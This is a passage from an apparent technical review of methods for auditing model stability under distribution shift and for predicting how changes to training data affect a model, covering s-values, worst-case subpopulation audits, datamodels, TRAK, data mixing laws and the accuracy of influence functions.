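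Stability against large losses is also harder to estimate, because it depends on rare examples with high losses. If losses follow a gamma distribution, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ only while the threshold is below twice the average loss. At four times the average, it shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

### Shifts that reverse a conclusion

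Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical conclusions, such as the finding that a treatment helps. They look for the smallest shift that brings a parameter $\theta$ to zero, and report

$$s = \sup_{Q}\big\{e^{-D_{KL}(Q\|P)} : \theta(Q) = 0\big\}.$$

An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift can overturn the conclusion. When $\theta$ is the mean of a variable $Z$, the s-value is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda Z}]$ over $\lambda$. In the hospital example, $Z$ is 15% minus the error rate of the patient's age group, and $s = e^{-0.263} = 0.77$.

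Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the cutoff should depend on the shifts one expects. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, the size of the shift when a group grows from 10% to 50% of the data.

Anscombe's quartet illustrates the measure. Its four small datasets give the same regression slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002), but their s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. A version of the measure lets only one chosen variable shift. When that is the horizontal variable, the first dataset's s-value drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.63. The second dataset follows a curve, so its fitted slope depends on which part of the curve has the most data.

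This measures training sensitivity, because the slope comes from refitting the line. The calculation is harder than for a mean, and for one coefficient among several, the search may stop at a local optimum. A faster approximation gives a lower bound on $s$, so a high result shows fragility but a low one does not establish stability.

Researchers can also use the measure to decide what to find out about a new population. In a trial of a US employment program with 722 participants, the estimated effect on earnings was 820 dollars, with a standard error of 492. A shift in age, education or previous earnings alone could reverse its sign. The estimate was 1,637 dollars in one part of the trial population and −848 dollars in the other. Gupta and Rothenhäusler took data mostly from the second part and reweighted them to match the first part's averages on those three variables, which brought the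 estimate closer to the first part's result.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) audited language model rankings by adapting the search that Broderick and colleagues had developed for economic studies, including the final check by refitting. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust. A lead that depends on two votes is poor evidence that the same model would be ahead with slightly different users.

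### Worst-case subpopulations

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) lets the user estimate how badly a model does on the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. The user also chooses immutable variables, whose distribution must stay the same, and mutable variables, whose distribution conditional on the immutable ones can change. For example, to study the effect of changes in how doctors order tests, an auditor would fix the distribution of patients' demographics and diseases and let the test orders vary.

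If only age can shift in the hospital example, the worst fifth of the patients consists of everyone over 70 and a quarter of the middle group, and has an error rate of 20%. The worst-case error falls to 15% when the subpopulation makes up 40% of the patients. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a size threshold like this 40% as a "certificate of robustness", because no larger subpopulation has a higher error rate.

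With many variables, the auditor has to estimate the expected loss for each combination of their values, and the threshold above which that loss puts a patient in the worst fraction. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for errors in both estimates. If those estimates converge quickly enough, the error in the estimated worst-case loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the method gives valid confidence intervals. Auditing small subpopulations requires much more data.

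Researchers audited a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using 10,000 patients from a hospital that ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. The 39% of patients for whom the audit estimated the lowest accuracy also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for this group. This is encouraging, but the two hospitals had similar patients, and the researchers chose this group because its ordering rate matched the second hospital's.

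The audit also showed that accuracy fell as test orders became less closely linked to sepsis, as they would be in a hospital that tests nearly everyone. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose that reviewers such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put such findings on a "warning label". Several FDA researchers later worked with members of the same group on *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), which describes a way to find patients on whom a medical model may underperform.

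### Restricting the audit to plausible shifts

A worst-case subpopulation can be implausible even when the user chooses sensible variables. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) simulate doctors who order a test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. In the worst-case subpopulation of any size below 27%, every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does.

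They instead have the user describe, with a few parameters $\delta$, how a particular mechanism might change. For example, $\delta$ could be an amount added to the log-odds of ordering the test. At $\delta = 1$, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The auditor then searches for the worst shift with $\|\delta\|$ below some limit.

The shifted data are still a reweighting of the test data, but the loss is not linear in $\delta$. Plain reweighting estimates it from the density ratios, which can be very noisy, and finding the worst $\delta$ this way is hard in general. Thams and colleagues use a second-order approximation:

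$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ shifts the log-odds of one binary variable $W$ that depends on $Z$, the slope $g$ is the average of $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, W \mid Z)$. As with susceptibilities, a covariance in the existing data gives the response to a shift, but here the covariance is taken over test examples instead of models. The second-order term is also a covariance, and the approximation's error is at most $\|\delta\|^2/2$ times the largest change in that covariance along the path to the shifted distribution. Standard algorithms can efficiently maximize the approximation.

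Thams and colleagues compared the two methods on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They generated the faces so that they could produce data from any shifted distribution and measure the true accuracy. The shifts had 31 parameters, which controlled how often attributes such as baldness occurred in different groups. The results are averages over 100 test sets.

| | Second-order approximation | Plain reweighting |
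|---|---|---|
| True fall in accuracy under the shift it found | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Average error in predicting accuracy under that shift | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The second-order method found a more damaging shift than plain reweighting did in 96% of the runs. Its advantage was in the search, since both methods were equally accurate at evaluating the shifts that the second-order method found. For the shifts that plain reweighting found, it predicted an average accuracy of 82.1%, but the true average was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that plain reweighting's search overfits by picking shifts for which the estimate is especially noisy.

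The method needs test data that include the attributes that may shift. It does not extend directly to changes in how faces look when their attributes stay the same.

### Auditing individual predictions

The audits above concern average loss, but a doctor may want to know whether to trust one prediction. The prediction intervals in JAWS contain the right answer with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, for a user-chosen $\alpha$. A wide interval is little help if a radiation dose is safe only within 10% of the ideal one, so Prinster and colleagues also reverse the calculation and estimate the probability that the prediction falls within the safe range. JAWS needs the density ratio, however, so the auditor must already know the covariate shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses unknown shifts by training a second model to identify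 inputs on which the first is unreliable.

### Inputs that the test data lack

Apart from estimation error, an audit's answer is exact, but only for the shifts in the set the auditor chose. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. In the hospital example, suppose the test data contain no children, but a fifth of the patients in deployment are children and the model misdiagnoses 60% of these children. The average error is then 18.4%, even though the age mix among adults has not changed.

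Missing data can even make a model look perfectly stable. If the hospital accepts errors of up to 35%, no mix of the three age groups reaches the threshold, so $I_y$ is infinite.

Namkoong and colleagues consider the restriction to the existing support minor because their measure depends only on the distribution of losses, and new inputs may well produce losses in the familiar range. Their argument holds for the unrestricted audit, which would count the misdiagnosed children as extra errors, but that audit gives the same result for classifiers with equal error rates. Restricting it to age groups makes it informative but also removes the children from its scope.

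In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) let the adversary move data points as well as reweight them, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. If points cannot move, their measure reduces to the ones based on reweighting. Allowing movement extends an audit to inputs near the observed ones. But each point keeps its original label when it moves, so the method assumes that the right output stays the same. The user also has to decide how to measure distance.

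Auditors can reply that they do not need the deployment data to reject a model. If a model became unsafe when the share of patients over 70 rose from 10% to 12%, a hospital would have good reason to refuse it regardless of who its future patients were. This argument works only for rejecting a model. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can create false confidence if the audit omits important real changes.

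Rejecting a model also requires that the shift be plausible, not just small. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), which defines a similar measure for statistical claims, notes that its measure "says nothing about how likely an adverse perturbation is". By KL divergence, the shift that selects misdiagnosed patients is about a tenth the size of the age shift, yet a hospital is far more likely to see an older population than one made up of patients the model misdiagnoses. An auditor therefore needs some knowledge of how populations vary, though less than a forecast would require.

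## Predicting from many retrained models instead of from a derivative

Influence functions and susceptibilities extrapolate from a single trained model, and most stability audits keep the model fixed. Other researchers measure the effect of a finite change in the training data directly, by training many models, each on a different version of the data. They then fit a formula that predicts a model's behavior from the version it trained on, including versions that nobody has tried.

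### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this at the level of single training examples. Choose a target input $x$, such as one photograph, and let $f(x; S')$ be the output on $x$ of a model trained on a subset $S'$ of the training data. A linear datamodel approximates this output by

$$f(x; S') \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i,$$

so each training example contributes a fixed amount whenever the subset includes it. To find the coefficients, Ilyas and colleagues drew random subsets, trained a network from scratch on each, and recorded its margin on $x$ (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class). They then regressed the margins on the lists of included examples. The regression was a LASSO, which penalizes large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. The penalty was essential, since datamodels fitted to 300,000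 networks without it predicted new subsets worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with it.

The main experiment used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. A machine with eight GPUs could train about 40,000 of them a day. The same networks served for all 10,000 test images, because each network can be run on every image. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Each actual margin was an average over 100 networks trained on the same half, since networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently. The correlation also pools all the test images, so it partly reflects some images being easier than others, although the relationship was close to linear for single images too.

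This result is weak evidence about distribution shift, because random halves of a large dataset have almost the same composition. If a group makes up 10% of the 50,000 photographs, its share of a random half has a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points, so that share would practically never reach 13%.

A more relevant test removed 10 to 1,280 photographs chosen for their connection to the target image. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images, though even 1,280 photographs are only 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for the smallest removal that would change a prediction, much as Broderick and colleagues did with derivatives. For half of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 200 specific photographs made the networks wrong on average.

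### The linear datamodeling score and TRAK

The same kind of experiment can test any method that gives each training example a score $\tau_i$ for its effect on a target. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, trains on each, and compares the outputs with the sums of the scores:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(x; S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

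This is the linear datamodeling score. Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Researchers usually report the average over many targets. A high score doesn't guarantee that a method predicts the sizes of changes accurately, because only the order counts. For example, a method that predicts every change at a tenth of its true size can still score 1.

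In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe datamodels as an "oracle" that often takes too much compute to use. Their method takes less compute and has five steps.

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Each example is then represented by its gradient, and training becomes a logistic regression on these gradients.
2. Multiply the gradients by a random matrix, which makes them much shorter but roughly preserves the inner products between them.
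3. Compute the scores with a standard formula for logistic regression, $\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the target's shortened gradient, the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the training examples, and the diagonal matrix $Q$ holds one minus the probability that the model gives each example's correct class.
4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets.
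5. Set the weakest scores to zero.

TRAK scored about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Earlier influence-function estimates did much worse, but Park and colleagues point out that the formula in the third step is itself an influence function that uses the Gauss–Newton matrix. TRAK thus combines scores computed from derivatives with an accuracy test based on retraining.

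### Why the best line differs from the tangent

Influence functions and datamodels both add up one number per training example, but the numbers mean different things. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a photograph, and a network gets the target right (output 1) if it trains on at least one copy and wrong (output 0) otherwise. With the full dataset, slightly changing the weight of either copy doesn't change the output, so both influences are zero. Their sum wrongly predicts that removing both copies would have no effect.

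Fitting the regression to random halves of the data gives a different answer. The output is always 1 when a subset includes the first copy, and 1 half the time when it doesn't, because half of those subsets contain the second copy. The regression therefore gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5. It correctly predicts a fall of 1 if both copies are removed, but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.5 if only one is. If each subset held 90% of the data, the coefficients would be 0.1, and the predicted fall from removing both would be only 0.2. The coefficients depend on the range of datasets used to fit them, and Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted with different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

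The same thing happens with a smooth curve. Suppose code makes up a share $p$ of a language model's training text, and the model's loss on code is $L(p) = 1 + 2e^{-4p}$. At a share of 10%, the slope of the tangent is −5.36. The least-squares line through the whole curve, from 0% to 100%, has a slope of only −1.58. That slope is a weighted average of the derivative over the range,

$$\int_0^1 6p(1-p)\,L'(p)\,dp,$$

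whereas the tangent uses the derivative at a single point.

| Share of code | True loss | Tangent at 10% | Best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.12 |
| 13% | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 100% | 1.04 | −2.49 | 0.70 |

For the step from 10% to 13%, the tangent is nearly exact, while the best line predicts less than a third of the true change. For the step to 100%, the tangent is off by 3.5 and the best line by 0.34. The best line is better for large shifts, but finding it requires training models across the whole range, and those models could also be used to fit something more flexible than a line.

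### Predicting the loss from the data mixture

Developers of language models have a smaller version of the problem, because a mixture of text sources is described by a handful of shares instead of thousands of separate examples. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, predict the loss on domain $i$ by

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big),$$

where $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the training text. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that no mixture can remove, and a negative $t_{ij}$ means that text from domain $j$ helps the model predict domain $i$. They trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them, and tested it on the other 8. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105.

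Fitting the formula at full size would require many full-size training runs, so Ye and colleagues extrapolate the losses first. They trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For every mixture, they extended the curve of loss against training time to 100 billion tokens, and then the curve of loss against model size to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses and used it to pick the best mixture. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture reached the default mixture's final performance in 73% of the training steps.

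Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, skip the extrapolation by assuming that mixtures rank the same for small and large models. They trained 512 models with only 1 million parameters on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, and fitted predictors of the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's general web pages. All 512 runs took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. LightGBM, a predictor made of decision trees, ranked 64 unseen mixtures for the larger model, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual one. Because losses differ between model sizes, the method predicts which mixture will do better but not the loss it will reach.

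A plain linear predictor did less well. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, refitted the RegMix data with added terms for pairs of domains, each proportional to the product of the two domains' shares. The table gives the rank correlations on unseen mixtures for the predictors, all fitted to the smallest models.

| Predictor | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
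| Linear | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Linear with pairs | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

With only 64 mixtures at the largest size, the difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. The pairs matter for interpretation as well as accuracy. Scientific papers from arXiv look unhelpful on their own, but their combination with Pile-CC has the strongest beneficial term in the model. Mao and Du take this as a sign that the two sources complement each other. If the target was the loss on Pile-CC itself, as it was for Liu and colleagues, part of the effect may be diminishing returns, because a beneficial product term also describes a loss that falls quickly with the first Pile-CC text and slowly after that.

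Researchers haven't agreed on the best formula. *Olmix*, the study behind the Olmo 3 mixtures, found that the ranking of formulas changes with the number of training runs, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed. In that study, Chen and colleagues got the best overall results from a version of Ye and colleagues' law. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an extended linear regression. Its mixtures gave lower perplexity than those from four earlier methods, including the exponential law and RegMix, in all four settings tested.

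### Whether small models stand in for large ones

Most of these forecasts depend on small proxy models responding to data as large ones do. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this on ten very different training sets, including six that each came from a single source such as Wikipedia. Proxies of several sizes and a 760-million-parameter model were trained on each set, and their losses were compared on six test sets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy, trained with 175 times less computation than the large model, were generally highly correlated with the large model's losses. For a proxy trained with 370 times less computation, the correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but still high on the other four.

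Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores for image classifiers of different sizes and used them to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used models 1,000 times smaller. The small models were almost as useful as the large one, but even 0.21 is a weak correlation, which they attribute to the limits of current estimation methods and to randomness in training.

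Studies from 2026 are less favorable to very small proxies. In *Olmix*, proxies with 1 million parameters, the size used in *RegMix*, had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models, while proxies with 15 million or more had correlations above 0.89. A likely reason the two papers differ is that *RegMix* predicted the loss on web pages, whereas *Olmix* averaged over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also reports that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they have not trained enough.

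Proxy runs can also mislead because they are short. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles with a large web crawl. A run with a sixteenth of the tokens and the same share of Wikipedia text repeats each article a sixteenth as often, so the harm from excessive repetition does not show up. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best web share in the short run was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. Cutting the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth as well restored the original number of repetitions and reduced the gap to 10 points. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, this correction widened the gap. The same problem applies to reweighting, since a large weight acts much like repetition.

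One response is to use the proxies to predict a range of good settings instead of the single best one. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between two later stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The exact best ratio did not transfer consistently from small models to large ones, but the range of nearly optimal ratios transferred much more reliably. Another response is to include model size in the formula, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) does. Its mixtures beat those of baseline methods on benchmarks for models with up to 55 billion parameters.

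### Cost, untried mixtures and unmeasured behavior

Retraining a large language model three hundred thousand times is infeasible, and even TRAK needs several trained models for its best results. Predicting the effects of data mixtures takes far fewer runs. Chen and colleagues found that the number of proxy runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of domains, and their standard recipe uses three runs per domain plus three. Choosing the mixtures carefully can also reduce the number of runs. In Mao and Du's simulations, designed mixtures, most of them with shares near 0%, 50% or 100%, matched the accuracy of RegMix's random ones with about a quarter fewer runs.

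A fitted formula is also reliable only near the mixtures used to fit it. Ye and colleagues argue that predicting a new mixture is only interpolation, because shares always lie between 0 and 1. This is an advantage over a derivative, since experimenters can cover even a group's growth from 10% to 100%, but the formula is reliable across that range only if their runs do cover it. Mao and Du's fit predicts the lowest single-domain loss for Enron emails, a tiny collection that RegMix's sampling rarely gives much weight. Mao and Du warn against reading such coefficients as forecasts of training on one domain alone. A formula based on domain shares also cannot predict the effect of changes within a domain, or of a domain that was missing from every run.

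Finally, the regression can only predict a behavior that some test measures. Liu and colleagues can choose a mixture to lower the loss on web pages because they can measure that loss on all 512 proxies. Researchers can keep the models, however, and running a new test on them takes far less computation than training them again. The target need not resemble the training data. Ilyas and colleagues allow it to be a synthetic image, and Ye and colleagues trained on one text collection and predicted the loss on another.

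Regression on small retrained models, or proxies, works only if the proxies show some trace of the behavior. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that accuracy on facts from synthetic biographies stayed near zero as models grew, then rose rapidly to above 60% past a certain size. A regression on the accuracy of models below that size would have nothing to fit. Measuring the loss can sometimes help, because it can change before any answer becomes correct. Khaddaj and colleagues found that on two tasks, HellaSwag and COPA, small proxies were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses closely tracked the large model's across training sets.

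## How large a reweighting the first-order estimate can handle

A first-order estimate can correctly predict the sign of a change, the ranking of several changes, or their sizes. The sign is enough to decide whether to emphasize a group of examples, and the ranking is enough to choose the most harmful examples to remove, but forecasting how often a model will misbehave after a shift requires predicting the size. Researchers have compared these estimates with the results of retraining for changes ranging from removing one example to reweighting an entire dataset. Most report rank correlations, which don't measure whether the predicted sizes are accurate.

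### Removing one example

Koh and Liang found that influence function estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested neural networks of increasing size and found a much weaker match.

The smallest network Basu and colleagues tested classified flowers in the Iris dataset, and its exact Hessian was easy to compute. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the actual change in loss on one test flower with the estimated change. The rank correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, as the loss became more sharply curved.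 Approximating the inverse Hessian added little error on this dataset, so they attribute the error mainly to the linear extrapolation.

They then tested larger image classifiers. For each, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects, with the deeper networks toward the bottom.

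| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With only 40 training images per entry, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be chance. The decline with depth is still fairly clear when the networks have weight decay. Weight decay itself helped less consistently, since three of the networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. The choice of images also mattered. In a similar test of the small CNN, the estimates ranked the most influential training images well but did much worse on those of below-average influence.

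For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But the retraining was unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more passes through all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. They question whether removing one image in 1.2 million can measurably change a model, and suggest testing the removal of groups instead.

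### When training stops early

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, but a network that hasn't finished training would keep changing even if the data were not reweighted. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five terms and studied how they vary with network width and training time. They found that the estimates often match retraining poorly but closely approximate the proximal Bregman response function, their name for the penalized training described in the account of damping. They argue that this quantity is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. It is less useful for forecasting, because the penalty limits how far the model moves and so makes the predicted change too small.

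*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by following the parameters through training. The predictions become less accurate as training on the reweighted loss continues. The paper concludes that, in general, influence functions can predict the effect of fine-tuning on that loss for a limited time, but not the effect of retraining.

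Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption of a minimum by differentiating the training process itself. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as one example loses weight. Each training step updates it by

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\,g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and $g_t$ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient (zero if the batch does not include it). With the random choices in training held fixed, this gives the derivative of one particular training run. Ilyas and Engstrom use unrolled differentiation in *MAGIC* (2025). According to Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation.

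A single direction with constant curvature $H$ and constant $g$ shows the difference. Starting from $r_0 = 0$, the formula gives

$$r_t = \frac{g}{H}\big(1 - (1-\eta H)^t\big).$$

The influence function gives the limit, $g/H$. If the curvature is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, then after 1,000 steps $r_t$ is only 9.5% of that limit, so the influence function overstates the change more than tenfold. Damping can largely correct this. Adding $\lambda = 1/(\eta t) = 0.01$ to the curvature gives an estimate of $91g$, close to the true $95g$. A damped influence function can therefore work well for a model that stopped training early, but the right amount of damping depends on how long the model trained.

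Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including long training with a shrinking learning rate, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component along flat directions of the loss. In their experiment with a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat component barely changed the outputs they measured.

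### Noise between training runs

Models trained on the same data differ from run to run, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution methods should predict how the whole distribution of possible models changes. They describe leave-one-out testing as "not broken, just noisy".

One experiment compared predictions from unrolled differentiation with the results of removing single examples from the concrete data and retraining. The correlation was close to 0 for single runs, but it approached 0.9 when the results for each removed example were averaged over hundreds of random seeds.

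A calculation shows why so many runs are necessary. Suppose the random variation between runs is ten times as large as the differences between the effects of removing different examples. Even a perfect prediction would then have a correlation of only 0.10 with the results of single runs. Averaging over 100 runs would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging over 400 would raise it to 0.89.

This weakens the evidence from ImageNet, since we would expect noisy retraining to produce a correlation near zero there even if the estimates were good. But it does not show that influence functions work for deep networks, because the experiment used a small network and a more accurate kind of derivative.

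The result also concerns ranking. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that when influence functions use approximations such as K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, the predicted changes often correlate well with the true ones but are wrong in scale by a large factor. The linear datamodeling score does not reflect this scale error. They correct it by multiplying the approximate inverse Hessian by the true Hessian, measuring how far the product is from leaving training gradients unchanged, and rescaling accordingly. This requires no retraining, and they found it necessary for EK-FAC's predictions to look reasonable.

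They partly tested the effect of the reweighting's size by removing a larger subset of the concrete data. The output distribution they predicted with unrolled differentiation was closer to the retrained models' distribution than the original models' distribution was. The prediction therefore beat the weak baseline of assuming that nothing would change.

A first-order estimate is easiest to confirm for reweightings of intermediate size, where the effect exceeds the noise but the curve is still nearly straight. As a reweighting gets larger, its effect grows while the variation between runs stays about the same, but the error from extending a straight line grows faster than the effect. Suppose the language model's loss on code, from the earlier curve, varies by 0.02 between runs. Raising the share of code from 10% to 10.1% changes the loss by only 0.005, too little to distinguish from that variation.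 At 13% the change is 0.15 and the first-order estimate is off by 0.01, so the estimate is useful and can be tested. At 50% the estimate is off by more than 1.

### Removing whole groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested much larger changes on logistic regression, where noise and convergence are not a problem. In each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups that would change the model a lot, such as examples with similar features or with large influences in the same direction.

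The estimates ranked the effects accurately, with rank correlations between estimated and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and the three quantities measured. However, the estimated sizes were often badly wrong and almost always too small. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example, for which the estimates did not consistently understate the effect.

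As in the line-fitting example, the error comes mainly from using the old curvature, since the remaining data hold the parameters less firmly. Koh and colleagues compared the estimate with a single step that uses the new curvature, called a Newton step, which matched retraining closely on most of the datasets. In one direction with curvature $H$, if the removed group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature and its total gradient is $g$, the Newton step is

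$$\frac{g}{(1-s)H} = \frac{1}{1-s}\cdot\frac{g}{H}.$$

The first-order estimate is $g/H$. A group's effect is therefore 1.33 times the estimate if the group has a quarter of the curvature, and twice the estimate if it has half.

The estimates rank groups correctly as long as groups with similar estimates have similar $s$. Suppose the estimated effect of removal is 1.0 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. If group 1 supplies 10% of the curvature and group 2 supplies 50%, the actual effects are 1.11 and 1.6, and the ranking reverses. With many parameters, even the sign of the estimate can be wrong, because removing a group may change the curvature more in some directions than in others. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which each failure occurs. Their theory allows much larger errors than they saw in real data, and they could not explain why the estimated and actual effects correlated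 so highly there.

Part of the understatement depends on how the weights are scaled. Removing a quarter of the data leaves the other weights at 1, whereas density ratios average 1 and would raise those weights to 1.33. Without a penalty on large parameters, retraining gives the same model either way, but the first-order estimate is 1.33 times as large with density ratios because the influences of all the examples sum to zero. If the removed group has average curvature, the Newton step makes exactly this correction. The remaining error comes from differences in curvature between groups, which made the estimate in the line-fitting example overshoot.

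Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups, including the examples written by each crowdworker in MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. The rank correlation for removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre. The most prolific worker had written about 35,000 examples, or 9% of the data, and retraining without those examples confirmed the sign of the estimated effect.

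These are good results for ranking, but they come from convex models, and Koh and colleagues left open whether neural networks behave the same way. The changes were also small compared with some distribution shifts. Removing 25% of the data produces a KL divergence of 0.29, while growing a group from 10% to 100% of the data produces one of 2.3.

### A predicted direction in percolation data

Two studies from 2026 use susceptibilities to choose new weights for a whole dataset and then retrain. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied percolation, a model from statistical physics. Each site on a 16-by-16 grid is occupied with probability $h$, and the dataset keeps only grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids with values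 of $h$ spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6. The model predicts the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row.

Here $h$ is a physical property of the data, so the susceptibility measures the response to changing it. Apart from a small correction, it is

$$\chi(h) = -\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big[\phi,\ \mathrm{Cov}_x(K,\ell)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of occupied sites in a grid, $\ell$ is the model's loss on the grid, and the observable $\phi$ is the average loss at that value of $h$. The inner covariance is over grids and the outer one is over a cloud of models around the trained one.

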